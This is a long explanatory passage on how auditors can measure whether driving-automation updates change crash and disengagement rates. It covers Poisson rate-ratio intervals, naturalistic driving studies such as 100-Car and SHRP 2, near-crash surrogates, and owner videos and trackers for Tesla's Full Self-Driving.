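To tell whether an update helped, an auditor has to compare two uncertain rates. Comparing their upper limits is a mistake. If the old software has driven 10,000 miles and the new software 1,000, both without an event, the rule of three gives the new software a limit ten times as high only because it has been driven less. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule for comparisons can lead to incoherent assessments.

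A better method is to calculate an interval for the ratio of the two rates. Suppose the auditor counts *a* events with the old version and *b* with the new. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is about the square root of the count, so the relative error of *a* is about √*a* / *a*, or 1/√*a*. Taking logarithms turns relative errors into ordinary ones, and the variances of two independent errors add up. Therefore:

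standard error of the log ratio = √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

To get a 95% interval, the auditor divides and multiplies the observed ratio by e raised to 1.96 times this standard error. The car owner described earlier recorded 12 mistakes in 600 miles last year and 8 in 200 miles this year, so the rate doubled. The standard error is √(1/12 + 1/8), or 0.46, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 4.9. The new software could make mistakes somewhat less often than the old or nearly five times as often.

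The same formula gives the number of events needed to detect a halved rate. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true log ratio has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors away from zero. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the standard error can be at most about 0.247. If people drive equally far with both versions, *b* will be about half of *a*, and the standard error is √(3/*a*). Solving for *a* gives about 49 events before the update and 25 after it. Smaller improvements take many more:

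| True reduction in the rate | Events before | Events after |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 5 |
| 50% | 49 | 25 |
| 20% | 355 | 284 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 |

A long record of the old version helps only up to a point. Even if the auditor knew the old rate exactly, detecting a halved rate would take about 16 events with the new version. Similarly, when Waymo compared its own record of 34 crashes with a human benchmark, it found that extending the benchmark beyond 100 million miles made almost no difference to the uncertainty.

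The amount of driving required depends on how often the event happens. If cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, 49 deaths would take about 4.5 billion miles, and the new version would have to cover the same distance. If drivers had a critical disengagement every 100 miles, 4,900 miles with each version would be enough. Frequent surrogate events such as near-crashes can therefore reduce the driving needed, provided that they rise and fall with actual harm.

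### Why miles per event is a volatile figure

People often report the distance between events instead of the rate, because "500 miles per critical disengagement" is easy to picture. When the count is small, a single event changes this figure a lot. If an owner drives 1,000 miles and has two critical disengagements, the figure is 500 miles per event. One fewer would have doubled it to 1,000, and one more would have cut it to 333. With none, it is undefined. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true average could be anywhere from about 140 to 4,100 miles per event. The same applies to minutes per error, which the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, has estimated from owners' videos.

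Even accurate figures are hard to compare when they are given as miles per crash. Waymo quotes an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for studies of automated driving. Increases from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash and from 250,000 to 500,000 both add 250,000 miles, but the first reduces crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%.

### Why real records are weaker than their counts suggest

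The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, but events in driving records tend to cluster. An owner who passes the same badly marked junction every workday may record the same mistake repeatedly, and a nervous driver may take over several times on one trip. If mistakes come in groups of four, 49 of them are equivalent to only about 12 independent ones. The standard error doubles, and the auditor needs four times as many events, or about 196 before the update and 98 after it.

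An auditor can allow for clustering by treating drivers as the unit of evidence. The auditor recalculates the ratio many times, each time with a random selection of drivers and all their trips, and checks how much the result varies. Even this method is unreliable with only five or six drivers, no matter how many miles they have recorded.

Analysts also tend to check the data repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false positive. If two versions are equally good and an auditor tests for a difference at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points during data collection, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of reporting a difference is about 19%. Auditors can keep that chance at 5% by fixing the amount of data in advance and testing once, or by using stricter thresholds designed for repeated checks.

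Extending a failed test causes the same problem. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the formula behind the rule of three to set how far a car must drive without a hazardous event. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), testers may not simply continue after such an event, because this raises the chance of approving an unsafe system. Suppose a company plans to drive 275 million miles without a death but, if one occurs, extends the test to 435 million miles, the right distance for a test planned from the start to allow one death. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

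If the company modifies the system after the event, it has to start a new test. Routine updates create the same problem for an outside auditor, because the earlier miles were driven with software that is no longer in use. The journal version of *Driving to safety* notes that developers will probably improve their cars during years of testing, and that proving safety may then take even more miles. For chatbots, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends stating in advance which changes to the service should trigger a new assessment.

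Frequent updates become a bigger obstacle as a system improves. Suppose 20 owners each record 200 miles a week. If critical disengagements occur every 100 miles, the group can collect 49 in just over a week. If they occur every 1,000 miles, it takes about 12 weeks, by which time the company may have released several new versions.

### Whether evidence from old versions still counts

The simplest way around this is to pool the versions and calculate one rate. That can give a useful average for a whole year of driving, but it assumes the versions have the same rate, when an auditor of an update wants to measure the difference between them. Keeping the versions separate avoids this assumption but leaves too few events for each.

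Partial pooling is a compromise that insurers have long used for customers with short records. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied it to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas over an estimated 116 million miles. In the classical form of the method, the estimate for each group is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate:

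estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × overall rate

The weight *Z* rises with the group's exposure and with how much the groups really differ. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, against 5.59 overall, but its cars had driven only about 7 million miles. Its weight of 0.115 brought its estimate down to 6.12. Jang also fitted a more elaborate model with separate effects for cities and software versions, and tested it by predicting each city's crashes from the other three. As expected, it did far better than a single rate for all cities, because Austin's rate was more than three times Phoenix's.

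That test supports partial pooling across cities, but it provides little evidence about pooling across versions. Jang calls each release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk," and the crash reports covered only three versions, two of them with sparse data. Waymo publishes mileage by location but not by version, so outsiders have to guess how far each version drove. Pulling a small group's estimate toward the average reduces large errors when an insurer sets a price, but it can hide a dangerous update from an auditor until many more events have occurred.

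*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) explains that when an estimate of the new version's failure rate starts from the old version's record, having more data on the old version makes the estimate move more slowly toward the true rate. The paper recommends estimating the change between versions, which requires expert judgment about what the new design does differently.

Relying on the old version's record can give too optimistic a result even when the new version is certain to be no worse, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. In an invented example, the old software is equally likely to be practically flawless or to make ten mistakes per 1,000 miles. An update leaves flawless software alone and cuts ten mistakes to one. The new version then drives 1,000 miles without a mistake. An auditor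 who still assumes the old mistake rates will conclude that the chance of faulty software is about 1 in 22,000, because software that makes ten mistakes per 1,000 miles would almost never have such a clean record. But software that makes one mistake per 1,000 miles would have it 37% of the time, so the chance that the new version is faulty is really 27%.

### What prior evidence can contribute

These all use Bayesian statistics, in which an auditor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and revises it as evidence comes in. The prior can also include evidence other than miles driven, such as engineering checks of a backup system that stops the car.

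Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* to recalculate the 275 million miles. Their assessor has to state only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the car's death rate is one hundredth of the human rate. They then choose the least favorable prior consistent with that belief. This prior places the other 10% of the probability just above the human rate, because that is the unsafe rate that miles without a death do least to rule out. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. That is an improvement by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

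The answer depends on a prior belief that people can dispute, but it is hard to start without one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an auditor who has seen no events should use all the available information, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. Two common ones, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, give required distances of 275 million and about 176 million miles. Stating the prior at least lets critics see how much of the conclusion comes from the driving record. The greater difficulty for an outside auditor is that most of the evidence that could justify 90% confidence, such as design documents and internal tests, is private.

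Zhao and colleagues also asked how many further miles a new version needs to drive after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is well above the 69 million that the old version needed because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design but has only 80% confidence that the update did no harm. Miles driven before an update cannot remove the doubt about whether the update made the car more dangerous.

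## Naturalistic driving studies with recruited and self-equipped drivers

Instead of relying on what owners post, an auditor can put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record every trip for months. Researchers call this a naturalistic driving study because the volunteers drive wherever and however they like, with no experimenter in the car. The auditor needs the owner's permission but not the carmaker's. Owners don't choose which trips to record or publish, so the recordings include the uneventful driving that posted clips leave out.

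The two best-known studies examined human drivers, but an auditor of driving software would follow the same steps.

### From volunteers to coded events

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) describes the first large study of this kind. The researchers used flyers and classified ads to recruit 100 people who commuted into or out of the Washington, DC, area. Owners of 78 of the cars received $125 a month, and the other participants drove a leased car for free. Counting replacements and the relatives and friends who borrowed the cars, the study covered 241 drivers. The researchers recruited many people who were under 25 or drove a lot, because they expected these drivers to have more crashes.

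Five cameras in each car filmed the driver and the surrounding road. Radar measured the distance to vehicles ahead and behind, and other sensors recorded speed, acceleration and location. Drivers could also press a button to flag an incident. Each car was recorded for a year or slightly more, which produced data on about 2 million miles and almost 43,000 hours of driving in total.

To avoid watching all the video, the researchers had software search the sensor data for "triggers" such as braking at 0.6 g or more (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). Braking at 0.5 g also counted if the car would have hit the vehicle ahead within four seconds at its current closing speed. The researchers set low thresholds, which miss fewer real events but produce more false alarms, so coders had to view more than 110,000 segments to confirm about 10,500 events. For each event, coders watched the minute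 before the trigger and the 30 seconds after it.

Coders then graded each event by severity. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, including a tire hitting a curb. In a near-crash, someone avoided a crash only by braking, steering or accelerating close to the vehicle's limits. Dingus and colleagues tried to identify near-crashes from sensor readings alone, but the readings were nearly identical to those from many harmless maneuvers, so people had to check the video.

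Coders do not always agree. In tests, 14 coders matched an expert's judgment 88% of the time on average. Their kappa was 0.65, on a scale where 0 means they agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. An auditor comparing two software versions should therefore hide from coders which version was running, so that their expectations cannot influence borderline decisions.

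The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) ran a much larger study of the same kind at six US sites between 2010 and 2013. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, report how they found and coded its events.

| | 100-Car Study | SHRP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 241 | about 3,400 |
| Crashes | 82, of which 69 had complete data | 1,549 |
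| Crashes serious enough for a police report | 15 (reported) | 271 (probably reportable) |
| Near-crashes | 761 | 2,705 |
| Segments of ordinary driving coded | 20,000 | 32,586 |

The 100-Car Study found 11 near-crashes for every crash with complete data, while SHRP 2 found fewer than two per crash. Much of that gap probably comes from how coders searched the recordings. For SHRP 2, Hankey and colleagues concentrated on crashes and reviewed the most violent sensor readings first, and they expect that many near-crashes remain undetected. Because the number of near-crashes found depends on how thoroughly coders search, an auditor has to search the recordings of every software version in the same way.

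### Ordinary driving as a measure of exposure

Continuous recording gives an auditor the total distance driven, which is needed to calculate crashes per mile. Published totals for SHRP 2 differ, however. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives about 35 million miles, while the Federal Highway Administration's *SHRP2 Safety Fact Sheet*, published before the database opened, gives 49.5 million. The crash rate is 44 per million miles using the first figure and 31 using the second.

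Often an auditor also needs to know how common some condition is in ordinary driving. Suppose a driver assistance system was on during 30 of 100 near-crashes. To interpret that number, coders examine 1,000 randomly chosen segments of ordinary driving, known as baselines, and find the system on in 400 of them. They can then calculate an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (30 / 70) / (400 / 600) = 0.64

Because the baselines are a random sample of driving time, the ratio of 400 to 600 is an estimate of the ratio of hours with the system on to hours with it off. The odds ratio therefore estimates the rate of near-crashes per hour with the system on, relative to the rate with it off. If the system had been on in only 100 of the 1,000 baselines, the same 30 near-crashes would give an odds ratio of 3.9. Someone who had only the 100 near-crash clips could not distinguish these two cases.

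Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, applied this method to the 100-Car recordings, using 20,000 six-second baselines. Drowsiness raised the risk of a crash or near-crash four to six times. Dialing a handheld phone had an odds ratio of 2.8 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.9). Talking or listening on a handheld phone had an odds ratio of 1.3 (0.9 to 1.8), so it may have made no difference. Dialing and talking or listening each accounted for about 3.6% of crashes and near-crashes, because drivers spent far more time talking than dialing.

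Mirror checks and other glances needed for driving were associated with lower risk, with an odds ratio of 0.45. Hankey and colleagues use mirror checks to explain why baselines matter. Drivers check their mirrors so often that the checks will appear in many crash videos, and a researcher with no recordings of normal driving could mistake them for a cause.

How researchers choose baselines can bias their results. Klauer and colleagues took more baseline segments from cars with more events and none from cars without events. They found drivers doing something unrelated to driving, such as eating or using a phone, in 54% of the segments, but that figure overrepresents drivers with more events. For SHRP 2, Hankey and colleagues prepared 20,000 baselines that included every driver in proportion to time spent driving above 5 mph. They also considered matching each event to ordinary driving in similar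 conditions, such as weather and road type. An auditor of driver assistance might prefer matching because owners switch these systems on mainly on easier roads, but the auditor couldn't use matched segments to estimate how often drivers use the system overall.

SHRP 2 recorded enough crashes for researchers to leave out near-crashes. In *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, Dingus, Guo and colleagues analyzed 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage. That number excludes 628 low-risk tire strikes, according to the AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that driving well above the speed limit carried about 13 times the risk. TheScienceBreaker's *Distractions and emotions key factors in vehicle collisions*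 reports that distraction doubled the risk and strong emotion raised it nearly tenfold. These are associations, and people who speed may also take other risks.

### Who agrees to a year of filming

Continuous recording prevents owners from choosing clips, but people still choose whether to take part. Those who accept a camera pointed at their face for a year may drive differently from those who refuse. The 100-Car volunteers also came from one metropolitan area and did little rural driving, and Virginia Tech (2005) notes that the study had no drivers aged 16 to 17 or 75 and over.

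The cameras seem to have had little lasting effect on how people drove. Drivers had fewer events in their first hour with the equipment, after which Dingus and colleagues saw no sign that they were still adjusting to it. Whether drivers owned the car seemed to matter more. Six volunteers who switched from their own cars to leased ones had 9 events in their first 10 recorded hours in their own cars and 18 in their first 10 hours in the leased ones. These numbers are too small to prove much, but larger comparisons in the study showed the same pattern. An auditor who lends cars to volunteers may therefore record riskier driving than owners would do in their own cars.

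Some trips are also missing from the data. Hankey and colleagues had to exclude about 15% of the SHRP 2 trip files they reviewed, mostly because the driver had probably not consented. If a household's teenager never signs the consent form, the study has no data on how the car behaves when that teenager supervises it.

These biases matter less when a study measures change over time, provided that the same volunteers stay in the study and use the car in much the same way. But the result may not hold for people unlike the volunteers, and a few volunteers can account for much of it. In the 100-Car Study, 64.5% of the primary drivers had no crash, while 7.4% had three or four each.

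### Whether fewer near-crashes mean fewer crashes

Counting near-crashes instead of crashes could save an auditor years of driving. Detecting that an update halved the event rate requires 49 events from before the update. The 100-Car fleet had 49 near-crashes in a little over three weeks, but it had only 15 police-reported crashes in about a year, so collecting 49 of those would have taken more than three years.

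Counting near-crashes helps only if they are a valid surrogate for crashes. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) set two conditions for this and tested both on the 100-Car data. Near-crashes and crashes must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must rise and fall together in different settings.

Some of the results support using near-crashes. Crashes and near-crashes had about the same number of contributing factors, 2.0 and 2.1 on average, and no factor appeared only in crashes. Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes, with each additional near-crash multiplying the expected number of crashes by 1.23. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes did not differ significantly by age, gender, lighting or weather, though with fewer than 70 crashes the study could easily have missed a difference. The ratio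 did change with traffic density, road shape and surface condition.

Other evidence suggests that many crashes differ from near-crashes in more than luck. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of 14 crashes. The definition exaggerates this contrast, since an event counts as a near-crash only if somebody takes evasive action, but it also means that a driver who notices nothing can crash without having a near-crash first. All 14 of these crashes happened when the vehicle ahead had stopped, whereas near-crashes and milder incidents were most frequent when it was moving.

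Guo and colleagues also found that combining near-crashes with crashes always gave smaller odds ratios than using crashes alone. They call this conservative, which is fair for identifying dangerous habits, because a habit that still looks dangerous probably is. But the same bias could lead an auditor checking an update to underestimate the harm it causes.

A simple equation shows what has to hold. If *N* is the number of near-crashes per mile and *k* is the number of crashes for each near-crash, crashes per mile are *N* × *k*. For an old version (1) and a new one (2):

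ratio of crash rates = (*N*₂ / *N*₁) × (*k*₂ / *k*₁)

If near-crashes halve, crashes fall only if *k*, the number of crashes per near-crash, less than doubles. The mix of events can change *k*. The 100-Car Study recorded 15 crashes and 380 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead, or one crash for every 25 near-crashes. In conflicts that involved no other vehicle, such as running off the road, it recorded 24 crashes and 48 near-crashes, or one for every two. Suppose driver assistance halved the first kind of conflict by keeping a better distance but increased the second by half because it sometimes failed to stay in the lane. Total near-crashes would fall by 39%, from 428 to 262, while crashes would rise from 39 to about 44. But most of the single-vehicle crashes were only tire strikes or other light contacts. If we exclude such contacts from both kinds, crashes would fall by 10%, far less than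 the 39% fall in near-crashes.

Automation can also change *k* by changing how drivers react. Guo and colleagues were studying risk factors such as drowsiness and did not count reaction among them, so they did not treat a driver's failure to react as an obstacle to using near-crashes. With driver assistance, the driver's reaction is one of the things most likely to change. In the invented example of an update that halved a system's errors but made drivers less attentive, crashes per caught error rose about sixfold and total crashes tripled. An auditor who counted only the errors that drivers caught would have reported that the danger had halved.

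Driving software can also make the triggers less reliable. A system that fails to detect a stopped truck may hit it without braking, with no near-crash beforehand as a warning. If an update makes the car brake more gently, fewer segments will cross the 0.6 g threshold even if the car gets just as close to other vehicles. Sudden braking for a shadow would produce more triggers. Coders could discard those, but they can't recover events for which no trigger fired. An auditor can miss fewer events by measuring distance and closing speed as well as braking, and by having coders watch a random sample of segments without triggers.

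Near-crashes can still be useful for auditing automation, but an auditor has to check *k* for the system in question, because the 100-Car evidence comes from people driving manually.

### Recording how people supervise automation

*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to cars with driver assistance. Over 37 months, the study (MIT-AVT) recorded 122 drivers and 511,638 miles in 29 vehicles: 23 Teslas and two each of the Volvo S90, Range Rover Evoque and Cadillac CT6. Some participants drove their own cars for more than a year, while others borrowed one from MIT for about a month.

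Borrowers had to pass criminal background and driving record checks. They then received about 90 minutes of instruction and practiced on a highway for at least half an hour, so they may have understood the systems better than a typical buyer, who can turn on driver assistance without this training.

The researchers filmed the driver's face and the road, and in some cars the instrument panel, and recorded messages from the car's internal network. They criticized earlier studies for analyzing only the seconds around a trigger, so they used computer vision software to estimate, frame by frame, where the driver was looking. This helps with the surrogate problem because it measures attention directly. If drivers watch the road less after an update, an auditor has reason to suspect that *k* has risen, even if near-crashes have become rarer.

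The distance is too short to show much about crashes, since at the 100-Car rate these drivers would have had only about four police-recorded crashes. The paper describes the study's design and leaves findings about behavior to later work. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one later analysis grouped hundreds of takeovers from Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise by how the car moved afterward. Outsiders cannot easily check such results, because the recordings are available through a consortium open to carmakers, suppliers and insurers.

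### Takeovers recorded by owners' own devices

Wang and colleagues assembled a public dataset, ADAS-TO, without equipping a fleet. It contains 15,659 clips of drivers taking over from driver assistance, recorded between December 2019 and February 2026, from 327 drivers and 163 car models across 22 brands. Of the routes with location data, 84% were in North America. All the clips come from windshield devices made by comma.ai, which record video of the road and data from the car's internal network.

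These devices run openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system that can steer the car within its lane and control its speed. A device can drive the car or only record while the carmaker's own system drives. The carmaker's system alone was active in 63.3% of the clips and openpilot's speed control alone in 16.0%. Both were active in 19.0%, and the rest were unusual cases. An auditor of a carmaker's system therefore has to separate the clips by which system was active. Clips in which both were active are especially hard to interpret because openpilot may have caused or prevented the problem.

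The owners are hardly typical either. Four experienced drivers supplied daily recordings, some data came from an earlier public collection, and the rest came from hobbyists recruited through online forums and user groups. People who install third-party driving software in their cars probably know more about its weaknesses than most owners, and may be more willing to test them. The median driver supplied 15 clips, while the 10 most active supplied 40% of the total, so an auditor should treat the driver rather than the clip as the unit of evidence.

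Software identified a takeover whenever driver assistance had been on for at least a second and then stayed off for at least a second. It saved a clip of the 10 seconds before and after each takeover. The driver's first action was braking in 39.6% of the clips, steering in 25.3% and pressing the accelerator in 13.5%. In 7.9% the driver did several of these at once, and in 13.7% the software detected no driver input and classed the takeover as the system switching itself off.

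Wang and colleagues wrote rules to separate forced takeovers from planned ones, such as those for a turn or a red light, and had four experts review 500 clips. The rules' labels matched the experts' 84% of the time. But of the clips the rules labeled as forced, the experts considered about 23% planned, so an auditor who counted every such clip as a system failure would overcount failures.

To find the most dangerous cases, the researchers selected clips in which the car was less than three seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead at its current closing speed, or was following less than 0.8 seconds behind it. 285 clips, or 1.8%, qualified. These criteria miss a car that drifts toward oncoming traffic when its own lane is empty ahead, so 1.8% is not the share of all takeovers that were dangerous.

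An AI model then examined three still images from before each of the 285 takeovers, along with sensor readings, and labeled the hazard. It attributed 78% of the cases to traffic, such as a slow vehicle ahead, and 13% to problems with the road, such as faded lane lines. In 59% it found a visible warning sign at least three seconds before the driver took over. The researchers had the model label each case three times and reconcile its answers, which reduces random errors but would not correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

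The clips can support occurrence claims and help an auditor learn which kinds of situations lead drivers to intervene. They cannot support rate claims, because the dataset does not include the miles driven with each system on. It also lacks baselines of uneventful driving and errors that drivers failed to notice. Contributors may still have the missing exposure data, since the clips come from longer recordings. The dataset also gives the openpilot version used on each route. With mileage for each version, an auditor could calculate how takeover rates changed between releases, though a lower rate could still mean that drivers had become less careful.

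## Videos and trip logs that Tesla owners publish

Tesla counts how far its cars drive between disengagements but does not publish the figures, according to Electrek. Outsiders judging FSD have therefore relied on what owners choose to publish, mainly videos of their drives and entries in a shared log. Supporters and critics of the company use the same material, sometimes the same clip.

### A near miss and a 20,000-mile streak

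*Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's account of a Tesla that almost hit a train because it did not stop at an active railroad crossing. The car was running version 14.3.7 of Full Self-Driving, the latest at the time. Thirteen months earlier, a passenger in a Tesla robotaxi in Austin had described a similar failure, in which the safety monitor on board had to stop the car (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*). The passenger liked the service and wanted Tesla to add more cars, so he had little reason to invent a fault.

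If both accounts are accurate, they show that the problem occurred and that Tesla had not eliminated it by August 2026. They do not show how often it occurred per crossing, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many active crossings its cars encountered in those 13 months.

Owners also publish successes. One owner's Model 3 drove 20,000 miles without human intervention, according to *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026). The rule of three would put the upper limit on the intervention rate at one per 6,700 miles, but the rule only works for a car chosen before its record was known. Suppose FSD needed an intervention every 2,000 miles on average, and 100,000 owners each drove 20,000 miles. About five of them would have a perfect record by luck, and a reporter looking for a story would find one of the five. This owner had also made headlines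 before for long-distance trips, which probably involve more highway driving than most people do.

### Grading videos as a driving test

An auditor can get closer to an error rate by counting every mistake in whole videos. The Dawn Project's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022) is an early example. The group, which campaigns against FSD, found 54 YouTube videos of drives with FSD Beta and analyzed 21 of them. It avoided videos with very positive or negative titles and tried to include as many channels as possible. Six showed version 8, from late December 2020, and 15 showed version 10, from September and October 2021.

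Graders who were not trained as driving instructors scored each video using the criteria of California's driving test. The test usually lasts 20 minutes, and a candidate fails by making more than 15 minor errors or a single critical one, such as disobeying a traffic signal. The graders also counted "likely collisions", cases where they judged that FSD would almost certainly have hit something if the driver had not intervened.

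The Dawn Project reported that critical errors had fallen by 52% and likely collisions by 58%, but gave no margins of error. The table adds margins calculated with the formula for the ratio of two Poisson rates.

| | Version 8 (2 h 16 min) | Version 10 (4 h 51 min) | Rate ratio, new to old (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely collisions | 9 | 8 | 0.42 (0.16 to 1.08) |
| Critical errors | 33 | 34 | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.78) |
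| Minor errors | 44 | 94 | 1.00 (0.70 to 1.43) |

The fall in likely collisions could be chance, since the interval includes 1. The fall in critical errors looks less likely to be chance, but three of the six version 8 videos contained 29 of the 33 errors. Without the worst video, the interval would run from 0.33 to 0.99. Minor errors did not become rarer.

The videos may also differ in ways unrelated to the software. All six version 8 videos came from the six days starting on Christmas Day, so traffic and weather probably differed from those of the following autumn. The group is hostile to FSD, and harsh grading would raise the error rates of both versions, but the ratio would still be right if the graders were equally harsh with each. Readers cannot easily check whether they were, because the study lists each video's date, version and length but not its title or channel.

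The study's evidence that FSD drove poorly in 2021 is stronger than its evidence that FSD was improving. Every video longer than 12 minutes contained at least one critical error. At version 10's average of one every 8 minutes 34 seconds, only about 10% of 20-minute tests would be free of them. To complete half of those tests without one, the software would need to make less than a third as many critical errors per minute in ordinary driving as it did in these videos. Only strong selection toward error-prone drives could produce a gap that large.

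The Dawn Project also predicted how long FSD would take to match human drivers. It calculated that an average driver using version 10 would have 475 likely collisions a year, about 8,500 times the rate at which insurers expect human drivers to crash. If the rate kept falling by 58% every nine months, FSD would match human drivers in 7.8 years, or around the end of 2029. This estimate depends heavily on the 58% figure, which comes from 17 events. At the favorable end of that figure's interval, FSD would catch up in 3.7 years, and at the other end it never would. The estimate also assumes that the rate falls by a constant percentage, which can't be checked with data from two versions. Likely collisions include brushing a gate or a sign, which a human driver might never report to an insurer, so the two rates don't count the same events.

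### Clips that exist because something went wrong

In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) used many more videos but looked only for "micro accidents," abnormal events such as abrupt braking or weaving that fall short of a serious crash. They searched YouTube, Twitter and three Chinese platforms for phrases that combined terms like "Tesla" and "automated driving" with words such as "crash," "fail" and "wrong." They went through at least ten pages of results for each search and kept videos that owners had filmed from the driver's viewpoint.

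This produced 490 videos, which the researchers cut down to 277 clips of about 30 seconds, each showing one micro accident. They removed duplicates and videos in which the road was unclear. They also removed many videos of normal driving, because they wanted to know what kinds of abnormal event occur and under what conditions. Risky lane changes and wrong turns made up 43% of the clips, unstable lane keeping 31%, emergency braking 20% and traffic violations 7%.

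Coders then recorded 15 features of each clip, such as road type, weather and errors visible on the car's screen. A machine learning model predicted the type of micro accident from these features with 74% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common type. Emergency braking was more likely in heavy traffic, and faulty lane changes were more likely on rural roads.

Every clip shows a micro accident, so these results can be used to compare the types but not to tell when micro accidents are more frequent. The data therefore cannot establish Xiang and colleagues' claim that rural roads and complex intersections are among the greatest challenges for automated driving. Faulty lane changes could make up a larger share of rural clips just because emergency braking is rarer in light traffic. To find out whether rural roads are harder, the researchers would have needed to include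 the ordinary driving they discarded, and to use footage that owners had not selected.

The same gap weakens the paper's finding about drivers. Online participants watched clips that stopped 0.4 seconds before the micro accident, and in 61 of 189 responses the participant expected something to happen. The paper concludes that two-thirds of drivers fail to recognize risky situations. But the participants were paid 50 cents to watch a short video, and they saw no clips in which the drive continued normally. Some of the 61 responses might have come from people who would have expected trouble in any clip.

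Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may prefer to upload videos in which the system, not the human, is at fault. They also describe the cars as Level 3, although a system that drives while a person monitors it is Level 2. The collection is still useful as a catalog of situations, such as highway forks or faded lane lines, in which an auditor could measure how often a system fails.

### How owners log their drives

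Unlike clips, the FSD Community Tracker records miles driven along with failures. Elias Martinez, one of the earliest FSD testers, runs the website with software that a Canadian Tesla owner helped develop. Drivers enter problems on the car's touchscreen during a trip, and the system stores the entries until drivers can upload them. Hetzner reports that the site publicly recognizes its top contributors every week. This rewards people for logging a lot of driving.

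The FSD Community Tracker defines critical disengagements to include takeovers to avoid an accident or because the car is running a red light. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane, or as a courtesy to another driver, is non-critical. A light tap on the accelerator to get the car moving does not count as a disengagement. The site also estimates how many problems Tesla has fixed by checking whether drivers report the same type of disengagement within 110 meters of an earlier one. A problem at a junction could therefore look fixed because a driver has learned to avoid that junction.

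Drivers have to apply these definitions themselves, and they take over for many reasons. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 people who used FSD Beta or Autopilot. Some took over because the car was about to run a red light, others because a passenger felt uneasy or the car's behavior embarrassed them in front of other road users. When new software arrived, some used it briefly to test its limits, while others temporarily stopped using it. The amount and type of driving in the log can therefore change in the weeks when an auditor most wants to compare versions.

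Elon Musk used the tracker in January 2025 to argue that FSD was improving exponentially. On highways, miles per critical disengagement had risen from 85 with version 12.5 to 724 with version 13.2, but in cities they had risen only from 21 to 40, according to *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025). Some of the version 12.5 highway data came from before Tesla replaced its hand-written highway software with a neural network, so the comparison included an improvement that drivers already had before version 13. Version 13.2 also ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer.

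Electrek reported that the highway figure then fell to 624 miles when the tracker had almost twice as much data on version 13. Over all roads the figure was 489 miles, compared with an average of 183 for version 12.5. Within a short period, an auditor using this one tracker could have said that FSD had become 8.5, 2.7 or 1.9 times as good.

### The spike in version 14

The tracker's record changed most sharply with version 14. Tesla first released version 14.1 to a small early-access group in October 2025. The distance between critical disengagements rose to more than 9,000 miles, then dropped by over 80% with version 14.2. In a 2026 post on a personal blog, Roth concluded that the drop, which critics had called a collapse in safety, was mostly an artifact of the measurement.

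Roth extracted data from the interface behind the tracker's charts. The website lists only its 100 most active testers, but he retrieved records for 387 by querying every identification number from 1 to 600. He also published his code, so readers can check the conclusions against his numbers. The table converts his numbers from successes to failures.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement, testers with 50+ miles | The same, all testers | Drives with any disengagement, testers with 50+ miles |
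|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 444 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 15.9% |
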